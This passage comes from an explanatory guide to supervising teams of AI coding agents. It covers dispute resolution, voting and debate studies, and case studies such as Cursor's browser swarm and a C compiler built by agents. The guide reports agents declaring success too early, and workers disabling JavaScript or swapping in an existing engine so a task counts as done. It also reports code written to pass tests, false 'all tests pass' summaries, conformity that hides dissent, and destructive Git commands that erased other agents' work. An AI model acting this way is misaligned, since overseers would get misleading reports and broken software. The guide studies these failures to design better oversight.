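| Fact | The tester reports that every read after a bulk update returns the new price. The reviewer reports that some reads return the old one. | Running the program |
| Meaning | The requirement is "A price change applies to all new orders". A customer put an item in the basket before the change and pays after it. The coder charges the old price, and the tester expects the new one. | An earlier written decision, or the owner's answer |
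| Trade-off | With the cache off, a bulk update takes 2 minutes, but pages load slowly in the meantime. With the cache on, it takes 20 minutes and pages stay fast. | A priority set by the owner |

In the basket example, both agents know that the program charges the old price, so running it again would add no information. In the trade-off, they may agree on every measurement, but whether 18 minutes are worth 2 minutes of slow pages depends on what the shop needs, and reviewing the code further can't show that. If the brief already gives page speed priority, the supervisor can apply that rule itself.

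Sometimes reports conflict only because the agents use a word differently. In an invented example by Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. The agent that informs the public takes this to mean "repaired" and announces that people can use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. Asking the grid agent for a specific input and result would have exposed the difference, because it would have reported that the substation could not yet carry a full load.

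A dispute can change class while it is being resolved. For example, a test may show that the reviewer was right about what the program returns, but the tester may respond that this behaviour is intended. The supervisor then treats the disagreement as a dispute about meaning.

### A test that separates the claims

Two bare verdicts can leave the supervisor almost where it started. Suppose 20% of changes have a severe fault. The tester reports "pass" for 40% of faulty changes and 95% of sound ones, and the reviewer reports "bug" for 70% of faulty changes and 25% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, the probability of a fault after a "pass" and a "bug" is

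$$\frac{0.20\times0.40\times0.70}{0.20\times0.40\times0.70+0.80\times0.95\times0.25}\approx0.23$$

The two reports nearly cancel out. This reviewer is 2.8 times as likely to report a bug in a faulty change as in a sound one, and this tester is about 0.42 times as likely to pass a faulty change as a sound one. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.2, which is close to 1.

Now suppose the reviewer supplies a test meant to reproduce the bug. Such tests fail on 60% of faulty changes and 2% of sound ones, so a failure is 30 times as likely when the change is faulty. The table shows how 1,000 changes move through the dispute, with counts rounded to whole numbers.

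| | Faulty | Sound | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 200 | 800 | 0.20 |
| "Pass" from the tester, "bug" from the reviewer | 56 | 190 | 0.23 |
| The same reports, and the reviewer's test fails | 34 | 4 | 0.90 |
| The same reports, and the reviewer's test passes | 22 | 186 | 0.11 |

These rates are invented, and a team would have to measure its own. Blind spots shared by the tester and the reviewer could raise or lower the 0.23. But the example shows why the supervisor should ask for a test before asking for a third opinion.

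A useful test gives a different result depending on which agent is right. The tester's whole suite might take 20 minutes to rerun and would probably pass again either way, especially if its expected values copy the code's mistakes. The reviewer's test might take a few seconds. If it fails, the supervisor compares the test with the requirement and returns the change to the coder. If it passes, the risk is about half of what it was before either report, which may be low enough for a minor feature but not for payments.

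A supervisor could skip the reviewer's test and always accept the tester's report. With these rates, it would be right in 190 of the 246 disputes but would release 56 severe faults. Running the reviewer's test reduces the severe faults released to 22 but returns 4 sound changes. Always accepting the reviewer's report would release none of the 56 faults but would return 190 sound changes.

### When the voters make the same mistake

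Another option is to ask more reviewers and take a vote. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896$$

If the subagents are always wrong on the same cases, the majority is right 80% of the time, so the team pays three times as much for the same accuracy as one subagent.

Majority voting among models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then formed groups and counted a test as passed if most programs in the group passed it. Single programs passed every test for a problem 88% of the time,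 and groups of five did so 91% of the time. This improvement was 44% of what independent errors would have given, and the figure was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

For groups of three, the figures were 43% and 27%. If the three reviewers behaved like these programs, their vote would be right about 84% of the time, or 83% if they all ran the same model. This comparison is rough, because Nogueira and colleagues tested models on writing code rather than judging it, and mostly used small or older models.

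Two of their other findings matter for choosing voters. Changing the prompt, such as by asking for an unconventional solution, had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. Three copies of one model with different role descriptions may therefore give similar answers. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where a supervisor most needs a second opinion.

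*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately by people also failed at the same time significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Hatton later found that using several versions can still improve reliability, so correlated errors reduce the value of a vote without necessarily removing it.

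Choosing better models doesn't solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Pairs of more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company.

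A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of that was luck, because 15 models were choosing from a short list of answers. A supervisor of coding agents can often find out which agent is right by running the program instead of taking a vote. It can use several reviewers to collect possible faults and then test each one, even if only one reviewer reported it.

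### Letting the agents debate

In a debate, each agent reads the others' answers and may revise its own, usually over several rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a simple vote among five copies of the same model, using seven sets of questions, mostly about mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy, with the best of nine combinations of format and number of rounds used for debate.

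| Model | One agent | Vote of five | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy was lower after five rounds of debate than after two in five of the six combinations of model and format. For Qwen, nearly all of voting's advantage over debate came from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate 76%. On the other six question sets, both averaged about 73%. The models were small and answered questions without writing code, so the results are weak evidence about disputes between current coding agents.

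Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 6 to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then reads five answers from peers that are right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five are right, and its new belief is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 60%. A particular debate may help or harm, but the expected belief stays the same unless right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. Asking for a failing test could make them more persuasive, since an agent with a false claim will find it harder to produce one.

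*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets this account beside another theory, in which debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, suggest what such a condition might be. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority withholds its dissent with probability c and repeats the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer as its own with probability a. Agents that speak openly sometimes change their answers after seeing dissent, and γ is the rate of changes from wrong to right minus the rate of changes from right to wrong. A small minority with the right answer grows if

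$$(1-c)\gamma>ca,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad c<c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold c* is about 0.55, so discussion can correct a nearly unanimous wrong answer only if agents withhold their dissent less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on puzzles in which each agent had some of the clues and only the combined clues pointed to the right answer. Subagents that have read different files are in a similar position. The researchers measured withholding by comparing each agent's public answer with the one it gave in a separate private query. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the benefit of discussion, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect.

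Open dissent was not always enough. Forcing agents to state their private answers helped only one of four models, because the other three already did so. Models that reason before answering often adopted the majority's view as their own. They also tended to share the clues that supported their answer and withhold the rest. A supervisor should therefore ask each agent to list any evidence against its own conclusion.

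### Agents that give in to a majority

How easily an agent gives in depends partly on who disagrees with it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models dropped their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when labels put the peers in the model's own group, such as other AI systems, and fell to 7.6% when labels put them in a different one. Even arbitrary labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect.

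One peer with the right answer didn't reliably help. When that peer belonged to a different group from the model and the wrong majority, the models gave in to the majority more often, 21.4% of the time. Group labels don't indicate who is right, so the supervisor should remove model names and roles before showing one agent's report to another. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the original rate to 6.7%, but reasoning had a less favourable effect in the discussions Mansuri and colleagues studied, so it isn't a reliable fix.

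Agreement at the end of a debate may also be shallow. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents gave in to a scripted majority even though their internal activity often still contained the fact that led to their original answer. Hiding an agent's earlier answer from it could make it give in much more often. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions when it couldn't see its earlier answer, compared with 8% when it could.

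*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that one agent's switch to a worse majority answer could be enough to make a group's discussion do more harm than good. The supervisor can reduce this risk by collecting every report before any agent sees another's, and by letting each agent keep its original report during later discussion. It can also keep votes hidden until all are cast, because Reid and colleagues warn that agents can conform when they see how others have voted.

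### Judges and stated confidence

A judge model can read both reports and pick the one to accept. This is quick, but the judge may share the mistake it should catch. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated judging by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared wrong answers as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

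A judge that reads arguments and code may do better than an answer key, but it still needs the requirement, the code and a definite question. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a checking agent with no criteria beyond "is this good?" will approve the work. It is safer to ask the judge for a test that would show which of the two claims is right, because the supervisor can then run the test, and a poor suggestion wastes only a little time.

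Stated confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. One began with the right answer at 63% confidence and ended three rounds later with the wrong one at 80%. In between, it had seen a plausible explanation repeated but no strong evidence.

A subagent's stated confidence is more useful if the supervisor has records of how often its findings at that confidence were right. If a reviewer's findings at "90% confidence" have been real 60% of the time, the supervisor should treat the next one as about 60% likely. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports an experiment in which votes weighted by confidence did slightly better with such a correction than without it, and slightly better than unweighted votes. The small gain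 suggests correcting confidence where records already exist, but not putting much effort into creating them.

### The supervisor's own mistakes

Combining reports seems to be harder for supervisors than handing out work. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as supervisors on 400 tasks, including finding the cause of software failures, searching the web and writing long surveys. The supervisor could create subagents and wait for their results but could not use tools or solve the task itself. A language model then graded how well the supervisor had divided the work, delegated it and combined the results. The grades for combining results were consistently the lowest of the three, and weaker models had particular trouble with this step.

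The grades agreed fairly well with a human annotator's, correlating at about 0.73 for combining results. The judge's instructions listed faults such as ignoring a returned report and trusting one subagent despite conflicting evidence, but Gao and colleagues don't report how often each occurred. None of the tasks required agents to write a program together. The closest task was finding the causes of software failures from logs and measurements, and the best supervisor scored only 10 out of 100 on it.

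*SwarmBench* also found that supervised teams scored much higher than voting. On long documents, for example, a team supervised by GPT-5.4 scored 48.8, while a vote among six models scored 34.9. But the voters were all small models such as GPT-5-mini, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a supervisor. Giving the supervisor lessons from earlier runs raised the score for long surveys from 48.2 to 54.7 and for software failures from 10.0 to 16.4. Gao and colleagues took those lessons from runs on the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on new kinds of work.

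A supervisor can make four mistakes when it settles a contradiction.

A supervisor should not accept a subagent's summary as proof. A subagent may report that "all tests pass" when three tests ran and the other 400 did not start. Anthropic warns that important details often get lost when information passes through the lead agent several times. The supervisor should have ordinary software rerun the test command and return the number of tests that passed, failed and did not run. These counts give it evidence without filling its context with a long log.

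A compromise between incompatible designs can break the program. If one agent recommends storing prices in cents, another recommends dollars, and the supervisor lets each use its own format, a price of 500 cents may become $500. Often the supervisor should choose one design, and any compromise has to pass the same whole-program tests as either original.

**Favouring the latest report.** Reid and colleagues note that language models can give too much weight to recent information in a long context. A newer report deserves more weight if it concerns newer code, but step 1 already accounts for that. To check for this bias, the supervisor's developer can present the same two reports in both orders and see whether the decision changes.

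An approval is weaker evidence if the supervisor reruns the agent until it agrees. The reviewer in the earlier example misses 30% of faulty changes. If the supervisor runs it up to three times and stops at the first "no bug", and the runs are independent, a faulty change gets through with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. An approval from a single run lowers the probability of a fault from 0.20 to about 0.09, but an approval obtained within three attempts lowers it only to about 0.14. If repeated runs are necessary, the supervisor should set the number in advance and count every result.

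### When to ask a person

Some contradictions have to go to the owner of the requirements:

- The requirement allows both readings, and no earlier decision settles it.
- Two valid goals conflict, and nobody has said which has priority.
- No program can satisfy all the requirements.
- The test that would settle a fact could cause damage, for instance by deleting customers' data.
- A serious risk remains after the tests the team can afford.

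When subagents disagree about a fact, a calculation can show whether it's worth paying a person to check. In the earlier example, an 11% probability of a fault remained after the reviewer's test had passed. If the fault would cost $5,000, the expected loss is about $540. Half an hour of a developer's time at $100 an hour costs $50, so the check pays for itself if the developer would catch such a fault at least one time in ten. If the fault would cost only $200, the expected loss is about $21, which is less than the $50 check.

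If 40 changes a day each lead to one such question, and each question takes ten minutes, a person spends 6 hours and 40 minutes a day answering them. If the supervisor settles 35 of them with tests and existing decisions, the other five take 50 minutes. A question that arrives in the evening may also hold up work until morning, and a person who receives too many questions may start approving the supervisor's suggestions without reading them.

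Pausing only the affected work reduces the delay. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system that does this. In one example, agents planning a trip find that the outbound flight clashes with an evening show. The system marks the two conflicting goals, suggests repairs and shows the predicted risk and cost of each, while unrelated planning continues. Zhou had not yet tested the system with users, so it is unclear whether it helps people decide faster or better.

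For the basket example, the supervisor could send this question:

> The requirement is "A price change applies to all new orders". A customer puts an item in the basket at $20, and the price rises to $25 before the customer pays. Should the customer pay $20 or $25? The program currently charges $20. Charging $25 would require adding a notice at the checkout, which would take about an hour. Only the checkout work is on hold until you answer.

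The owner can answer this without reading any code. An open question such as "How should price changes work?" would take longer, and the answer might not cover the basket.

### Recording the decision

The supervisor needs a record that other agents can use without reading the dispute:

> **Decision 14, on version 4f2a9c.** A customer pays the price shown when the item went into the basket. The shop's owner chose this reading of "new orders". For example, a customer who adds an item at $20 pays $20 even if the price is then raised to $25. This decision affects checkout, order emails, refunds and their tests.

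For a factual dispute, the record should also contain the command that settled it and the result. The tester can then add the reviewer's test to the permanent suite, so that it fails if a later change brings the fault back.

The supervisor should tell every agent affected by its decision, not only the two that disagreed. For example, the agent that writes order emails may have assumed that customers pay the new price, even though it took no part in the dispute. The supervisor should send that agent the decision as it would send a change to the contract, and reopen the agent's task if it is already finished.

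The decision should stand until the requirement changes or someone produces an example that it didn't consider.

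## Choosing a supervision structure for a large project

One supervisor can assign the work and settle the disputes in a small pipeline. In a project with hundreds of tasks, it either fills its context with detail or keeps the other agents waiting. Companies that have built large programs with agents have tried four structures:

| Structure | Who decides what to do next | Who writes | Who checks | Failure it tends to leave |
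|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals with a shared task list | Each agent, by claiming a task | Every agent | Each agent, with shared tests | Nobody takes the hard tasks or looks after the design |
| Planners with workers | Planners, which can start further planners | Workers | Tests, plus any review agents the team adds | Two planners solve the same problem in different ways |
| Manager with child agents | The manager | The children | The manager, as it combines the results | One child's discovery doesn't reach the others |
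| Fixed program as scheduler | Ordinary software, using a list of tasks and dependencies | Agents, one task each | Reviewers and tests that the software starts | Two agents clash because the list lacks a dependency |

The evidence comes mostly from companies describing their own projects, and none of them compared two of these structures on the same job.

### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, tried several structures while building a web browser called FastRender. The engineer in charge, Wilson Lin, began with a single agent. It lost track of the plan and kept reporting success far too early, so he moved to a team of agents.

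Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first team of agents with equal status. They coordinated through one shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing and claimed a task. A lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task. But twenty agents produced only as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock.

This can happen because only one agent can hold the lock at a time. If each agent needs it for a share f of its working time, the team can produce at most 1/f times the output of one agent. With f at 5%, twenty agents could all stay busy. If the lock limits the team to the output of two or three agents, f is between a third and a half, which fits Lin's observation that agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some also crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking the lock.

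Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but an edit failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Such changes are an easy way to meet a local goal, since a minor edit completes a task as well as a major one. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem from beginning to end.

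### Planners, workers and the integrator

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that followed. In the first, a planner wrote a plan, an executor took responsibility for achieving it and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. With one agent responsible for the outcome, many of the coordination problems disappeared. But each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change partway through.

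Cursor therefore let the executor plan continuously and dropped the separate planner and the judge. The executor now had nine duties, including research, code review, merging and deciding when the project was finished. It paused at random, did workers' tasks itself, and again declared the project complete too early.

The final design separates planning from writing code. A root planner is responsible for the whole request and doesn't write any code itself. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker edits its own copy of the program and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a hand-off describing its concerns, findings and any departures from the instructions. The planner receives these reports even after it considers its part done, so it can still react to a late discovery.

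Cursor had also added an integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (recorded sets of edits) an hour, so a single integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each. Cursor removed the role and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. A merge queue also limits how quickly changes can be merged, although it can test several patches in one batch.

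Requiring every commit to be free of errors also slowed the system, because many agents could try to fix the same typo and overwrite each other's repairs. Cursor decided to tolerate small errors. Lin says, without giving counts, that the error rate stayed steady because agents soon fixed them. He suggests a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a copy of the program and repairs it for release. The approach also relies on agents noticing errors, as they do when code no longer compiles. They would have no reason to fix a stale price, because it would not stop their work.

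Some worker agents finished their tasks in ways that left the browser incomplete. Lin gave two examples in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). One agent switched off JavaScript because the browser's own JavaScript engine wasn't ready. Another added an existing engine, QuickJS, instead of waiting for the agents building the new one.

The supervision structure also couldn't compensate for a vague request. Instructions to implement the web's technical specifications led agents to work on obscure features, and the first simple version's design couldn't be extended into a full browser. Lin found that "Generate 20-100 tasks" produced much more ambitious plans than "generate many tasks", and that a prohibition such as "no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish.

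### How good the browser was

Cursor's system ran for about a week, with roughly 2,000 agents at its peak, and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. When Cursor announced the browser in January 2026, the project was failing its own automatic checks and had no build instructions. Willison tried it a few days later, after Cursor had added instructions, and described the results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). The browser displayed Google's home page and his blog legibly, but with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button.

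Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives FastRender's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm has seen. A change would take about four times as long as in a program rated four stars. The architecture scored 2.1 because the components depend heavily on each other. The firm, which sells the tool that calculated these scores, didn't test how well the browser displays pages.

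Software Improvement Group also describes a program of over 3 million lines. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a count of 3.16 million lines includes copied third-party code, test files and the agents' notes. If the firm analysed all of that, the low score may partly reflect code the agents didn't write. But Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the Servo browser engine, also criticised the design, calling the code "a tangle of spaghetti". He wants people involved at every level, with agents adding features only in patterns that experts have approved.

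It's also unclear how much FastRender gained from having so many agents. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a basic browser that one person built with a single Codex agent in three days. It has 20,000 lines of code, uses no outside Rust libraries and displayed Willison's blog well apart from a missing image. FastRender attempts much more, but displaying simple pages evidently didn't require thousands of agents.

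### Cursor's second swarm

Cursor later rebuilt the system. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, concedes that the browser "fell far short of polished software". The new swarm keeps the planners and workers but handles their disagreements differently:

| Problem | Cursor's change |
|---|---|
| Two planners, unaware of each other, build the same thing in different ways | Planners make the design decisions themselves and must ensure that no two parts of the project decide the same question |
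| Two planners keep reversing each other's edits | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a reference that the compiler checks. If documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them |
| Workers resolve merge conflicts badly, either overwriting the other change or abandoning their own | A neutral agent resolves the conflict for both sides |
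| Many agents add code to the same file until it becomes huge | A worker flags the file, the system blocks new commits to it, and another agent splits it up |
| Agents avoid changing central code even when it needs to change | An agent may make a focused change outside its task if it explains why in a comment. Code that relied on the old version stops compiling, and the agents that see the errors read the comment and adapt |

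Using a neutral merging agent reverses Lin's January conclusion that workers could handle conflicts themselves. The agent has a narrower role than the old integrator, because it acts only when two changes conflict, whereas all work had to pass through the integrator.

Cursor also tried giving reviewers different information. Some saw a worker's full history, others only its output, and others only the program. No kind of reviewer caught every fault, but Lin suspects combining them did much to keep quality steady. He doesn't report how many faults each kind found.

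To compare the two swarms, Cursor had each rebuild the database engine SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or internet access. It scored the results on millions of queries with known answers, a test the agents didn't know about. Both swarms had the same amount of time and used the same four combinations of models. Some combinations used one model throughout, and others paired a strong planner with a cheaper worker.

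| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Test score after four hours, all combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Commits in the first two hours, Grok 4.5 | 68,000 | about 970 |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program, Grok 4.5 | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 planner with Composer 2.5 workers | 64,305 | 9,908 |

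Cursor stopped the old Grok run in under two hours because its conflicts kept accelerating. All four runs of the new swarm eventually passed the whole test.

Conflicts fell partly because the new Grok run made fewer commits. The old run had about one conflict per commit. If the new one kept its early pace, it made about 1,900 commits in four hours, so it may have had up to one conflict for every two commits. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from avoiding tens of thousands of pointless edits. Cursor also replaced Git with its own version-control system, which can handle about 1,000 commits a second, but that speed can't have mattered much in a run with eight commits a minute.

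This is the best comparison any of the companies published, but Lin describes just one run for each combination. Cursor also changed many things at once, so we can't tell how much the neutral merging agent or the shared documents contributed. Both swarms used planners and workers, so the result doesn't favour that structure over another. The result may not hold for every model either. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model's runs spiralled out of control, so Cursor replaced it with GPT-5.5.

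A strong planner may be able to work with cheap workers, judging by the costs in Cursor's experiment. The run with Opus 4.8 as the planner and Composer 2.5 as the workers cost $1,339, compared with $10,565 for GPT-5.5 in both roles. Opus 4.8 in both roles cost $5,153, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, but Cursor graded that run only informally. Cursor doesn't report a single-agent run, so the experiment doesn't show whether a swarm produces better work than one agent. Lyu and colleagues did compare the two, and found that cheaper subagents lowered the score without saving money.

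### A compiler without a supervisor

In February 2026, Carlini reported on a team of equals that worked much better than Cursor's. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6, with no supervising agent and no way to message each other, wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computation. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

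An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and the agent that made it chose a different task. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its copy, submitted its own work and deleted the file. A new session then started with an empty context.

Cursor's agents had all needed the same lock, while each of these locks covered a single task, so agents rarely had to wait. That probably explains much of the difference in output, though the projects and models also differed. The tests also helped because they served as a record of finished work, so the agents didn't have to maintain one. Each failing test was a task that still needed doing, and it dropped off the list when it passed.

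To save time, agents could run a random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent had its own fixed sample, so it could notice when something that used to work had broken. With 10% samples, the chance that at least one of sixteen agents runs a given test is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. With 1% samples, it is about 15%, so the team still needs full runs.

Carlini also gave a few agents jobs that the agents of equal rank would have neglected. One removed duplicate code, another improved the program's structure, and a third maintained the documentation.

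### One kernel bug and sixteen agents

The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, each could work on a different failing test or small program. The kernel was one large task with a single result, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it in its own copy, and overwrote the others' fixes, which made sixteen agents no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler he could trust. A new test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the selected files hadn't triggered a fault. If it failed, the agent compiled some of those files with GCC instead and tried again.

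Take a simplified kernel of eight files, A to H, where files C and G each trigger a different fault in the new compiler. Two agents start with different halves, and GCC compiles everything else:

| Run | Agent 1's files | Kernel | Agent 2's files | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | fails | E, F, G, H | fails |
| 2 | A, B | works | E, F | works |
| 3 | C | fails | G | fails |

After three runs, the agents can each repair a different fault. If the new compiler had compiled all eight files, both agents would have worked on whichever fault stopped the kernel first.

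Some faults still escaped this search because they appeared only when the new compiler handled certain pairs of files together. Carlini looked for these pairs with delta debugging, which repeatedly removes parts of a failing case until only those needed for the failure remain. Two patches that fail only after a merge pose the same problem.

The method requires a trusted replacement with the same interfaces for every part. A team rewriting an old program often has these replacements and can swap in new parts a few at a time. A team building something new usually doesn't, so it has to write separate tests for the parts or let fewer agents work on the task.

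### What the compiler still got wrong

Near the end, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini added automatic checks on commits to prevent this, but fixes and new features kept breaking working code as he tried to remove the last limitations.

The compiler's code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors exceeded 60 KB, while Linux allows 32 KB, so the compiler called GCC for that stage. The demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because the agents' own versions still had bugs. Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler produced programs that ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with none.

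Outside testers found more serious faults. Regehr's (2026) research group makes two tools that generate random C programs for testing compilers. He cites an early trial in which the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. He then had Codex repair each fault he found. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 further tests with each tool found no mistranslations. Regehr considers the original bugs basic and expects others in parts of C that his tools don't cover.

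Lattner (2026), who built the widely used compiler Clang, is more critical of the design in *The Claude C Compiler*. He found a coherent textbook structure but also signs that the agents had written code to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem, and he doubts that the compiler will work well beyond its tests. Regehr's 11 repairs are some evidence against this, since a compiler built entirely around its tests would probably have needed far more. The compiler's failures on Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests, mainly from accepting invalid programs, support Lattner's doubt.

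### A manager with child agents

Cognition's manager Devin, which divides a task among child Devins, is closer to the ordinary supervisor. Yan has in mind work such as a feature that takes ten pull requests or a migration that affects a dozen services. He considers looser networks, in which agents negotiate freely, "mostly a distraction".

Yan partly blames training for the faults he reports. He says managers give overly detailed orders because models learned to delegate on small tasks, and child agents don't report their discoveries because training hadn't required them to. Cursor asks every worker to include its findings and concerns in the hand-off so that discoveries aren't lost.

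Cognition says that each fault took dedicated work to fix and that it is still working on all of them. It doesn't report how often the faults occur or how many projects succeed.

### A fixed program as scheduler

Scheduling doesn't require a language model. Atlassian, which sells the task tracker Jira, first had an agent direct the other agents, but found that it drifted from the plan as they did. A small program now does much of the scheduling. It repeatedly checks the Jira board for tasks whose prerequisites are all done, marks each one as in progress to lock it, and gives it to an agent. When the agent marks its task as done, the program can start the tasks that depended on it.

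The program makes the same choice whenever the board is the same, uses no tokens, and can resume after a crash because the board holds the state of the work. But it depends entirely on the listed prerequisites, so if nobody has linked the cache and the bulk update, it will start both at once. It also accepts "done" from an agent whose work is wrong, unless a test or reviewer must approve the change first. Atlassian gives no measurements and has an obvious interest in recommending Jira.

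*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the use of scripted workflows on a larger scale. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, was 535,496 lines of Zig code. Over 11 days in May 2026, Sumner used about 50 workflows to have Claude agents translate it into Rust, watching the output and changing the workflows when something went wrong. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their findings.

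Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate common patterns, had agents work out how long each piece of data must stay in memory, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. The agents still got in each other's way within two minutes, because they shared one working copy and some ran Git commands that set aside or erased every uncommitted change, including other agents' work. Sumner banned those commands, then split the work across four copies with 16 agents each.

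None of the translated code worked at first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports about 1,600 compiler errors, which the agents fixed in roughly 12 hours. Later workflows repaired individual commands and then the failing tests. The Decoder puts the cost at about $165,000.

A fixed schedule suited this project because the old program already established how the code was divided into files, what the interfaces were and how the program should behave. Its tests, with a million assertions, were written in a third language and could run on either version. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this too is a company's account of its own tools.

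### Matching the project to the structure

Anthropic has published advice on five coordination patterns, based on its experience with development teams. Two are the loop between a reviewer and a coder, and the manager with subagents. In a third, "agent teams", workers take tasks from a queue and keep their context from one task to the next. In the fourth, a "message bus", software forwards messages to the agents that handle each topic. In the fifth, agents have no coordinator and read from and write to a shared store.

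Anthropic recommends starting with a manager and subagents, then changing the structure only where it causes trouble. For example, if every finding has to go through the manager, a shared store may be faster. But two agents can keep answering each other's notes without making progress, so the store needs a stopping rule, such as a time limit. A message bus suits work that arrives unpredictably, such as security alerts, better than a planned program. It can fail without raising an error if it sends a message to the wrong agent.

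The companies disagree about how long a worker should keep its context. Anthropic expects agents in a team to improve as they learn their part of the program. Carlini started a new session for every task, and Lin still needed regular fresh starts to stop agents drifting. A compromise is to keep a worker on one part of the program but have it write down what it learned before each fresh start.

This advice has less support than the findings from controlled experiments on smaller jobs. Kim and colleagues found only small differences between structures on software repairs, and the delegating supervisor in ParallACT did no better than a single agent. Neither experiment involved a program too large for one agent. The large projects involved such programs, but they also had unusually clear tests of success. Yan makes this point about the browser and the compiler, and it applies equally to SQLite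 and Bun. Compilers and databases are also familiar problems with many public examples. A company's internal software often has neither a complete specification nor a million existing checks.

The table is therefore a starting point for choosing a structure, and the last column gives the basis for each row.

| Interfaces between the parts | Test of the whole program | Need for speed | Structure to try first | Basis |
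|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, or nobody can list them yet, but one agent can handle the job | Any quality | Low | One writer, with helpers that search and review | Experiments on small tasks by Khatua and colleagues and by Mediratta and colleagues |
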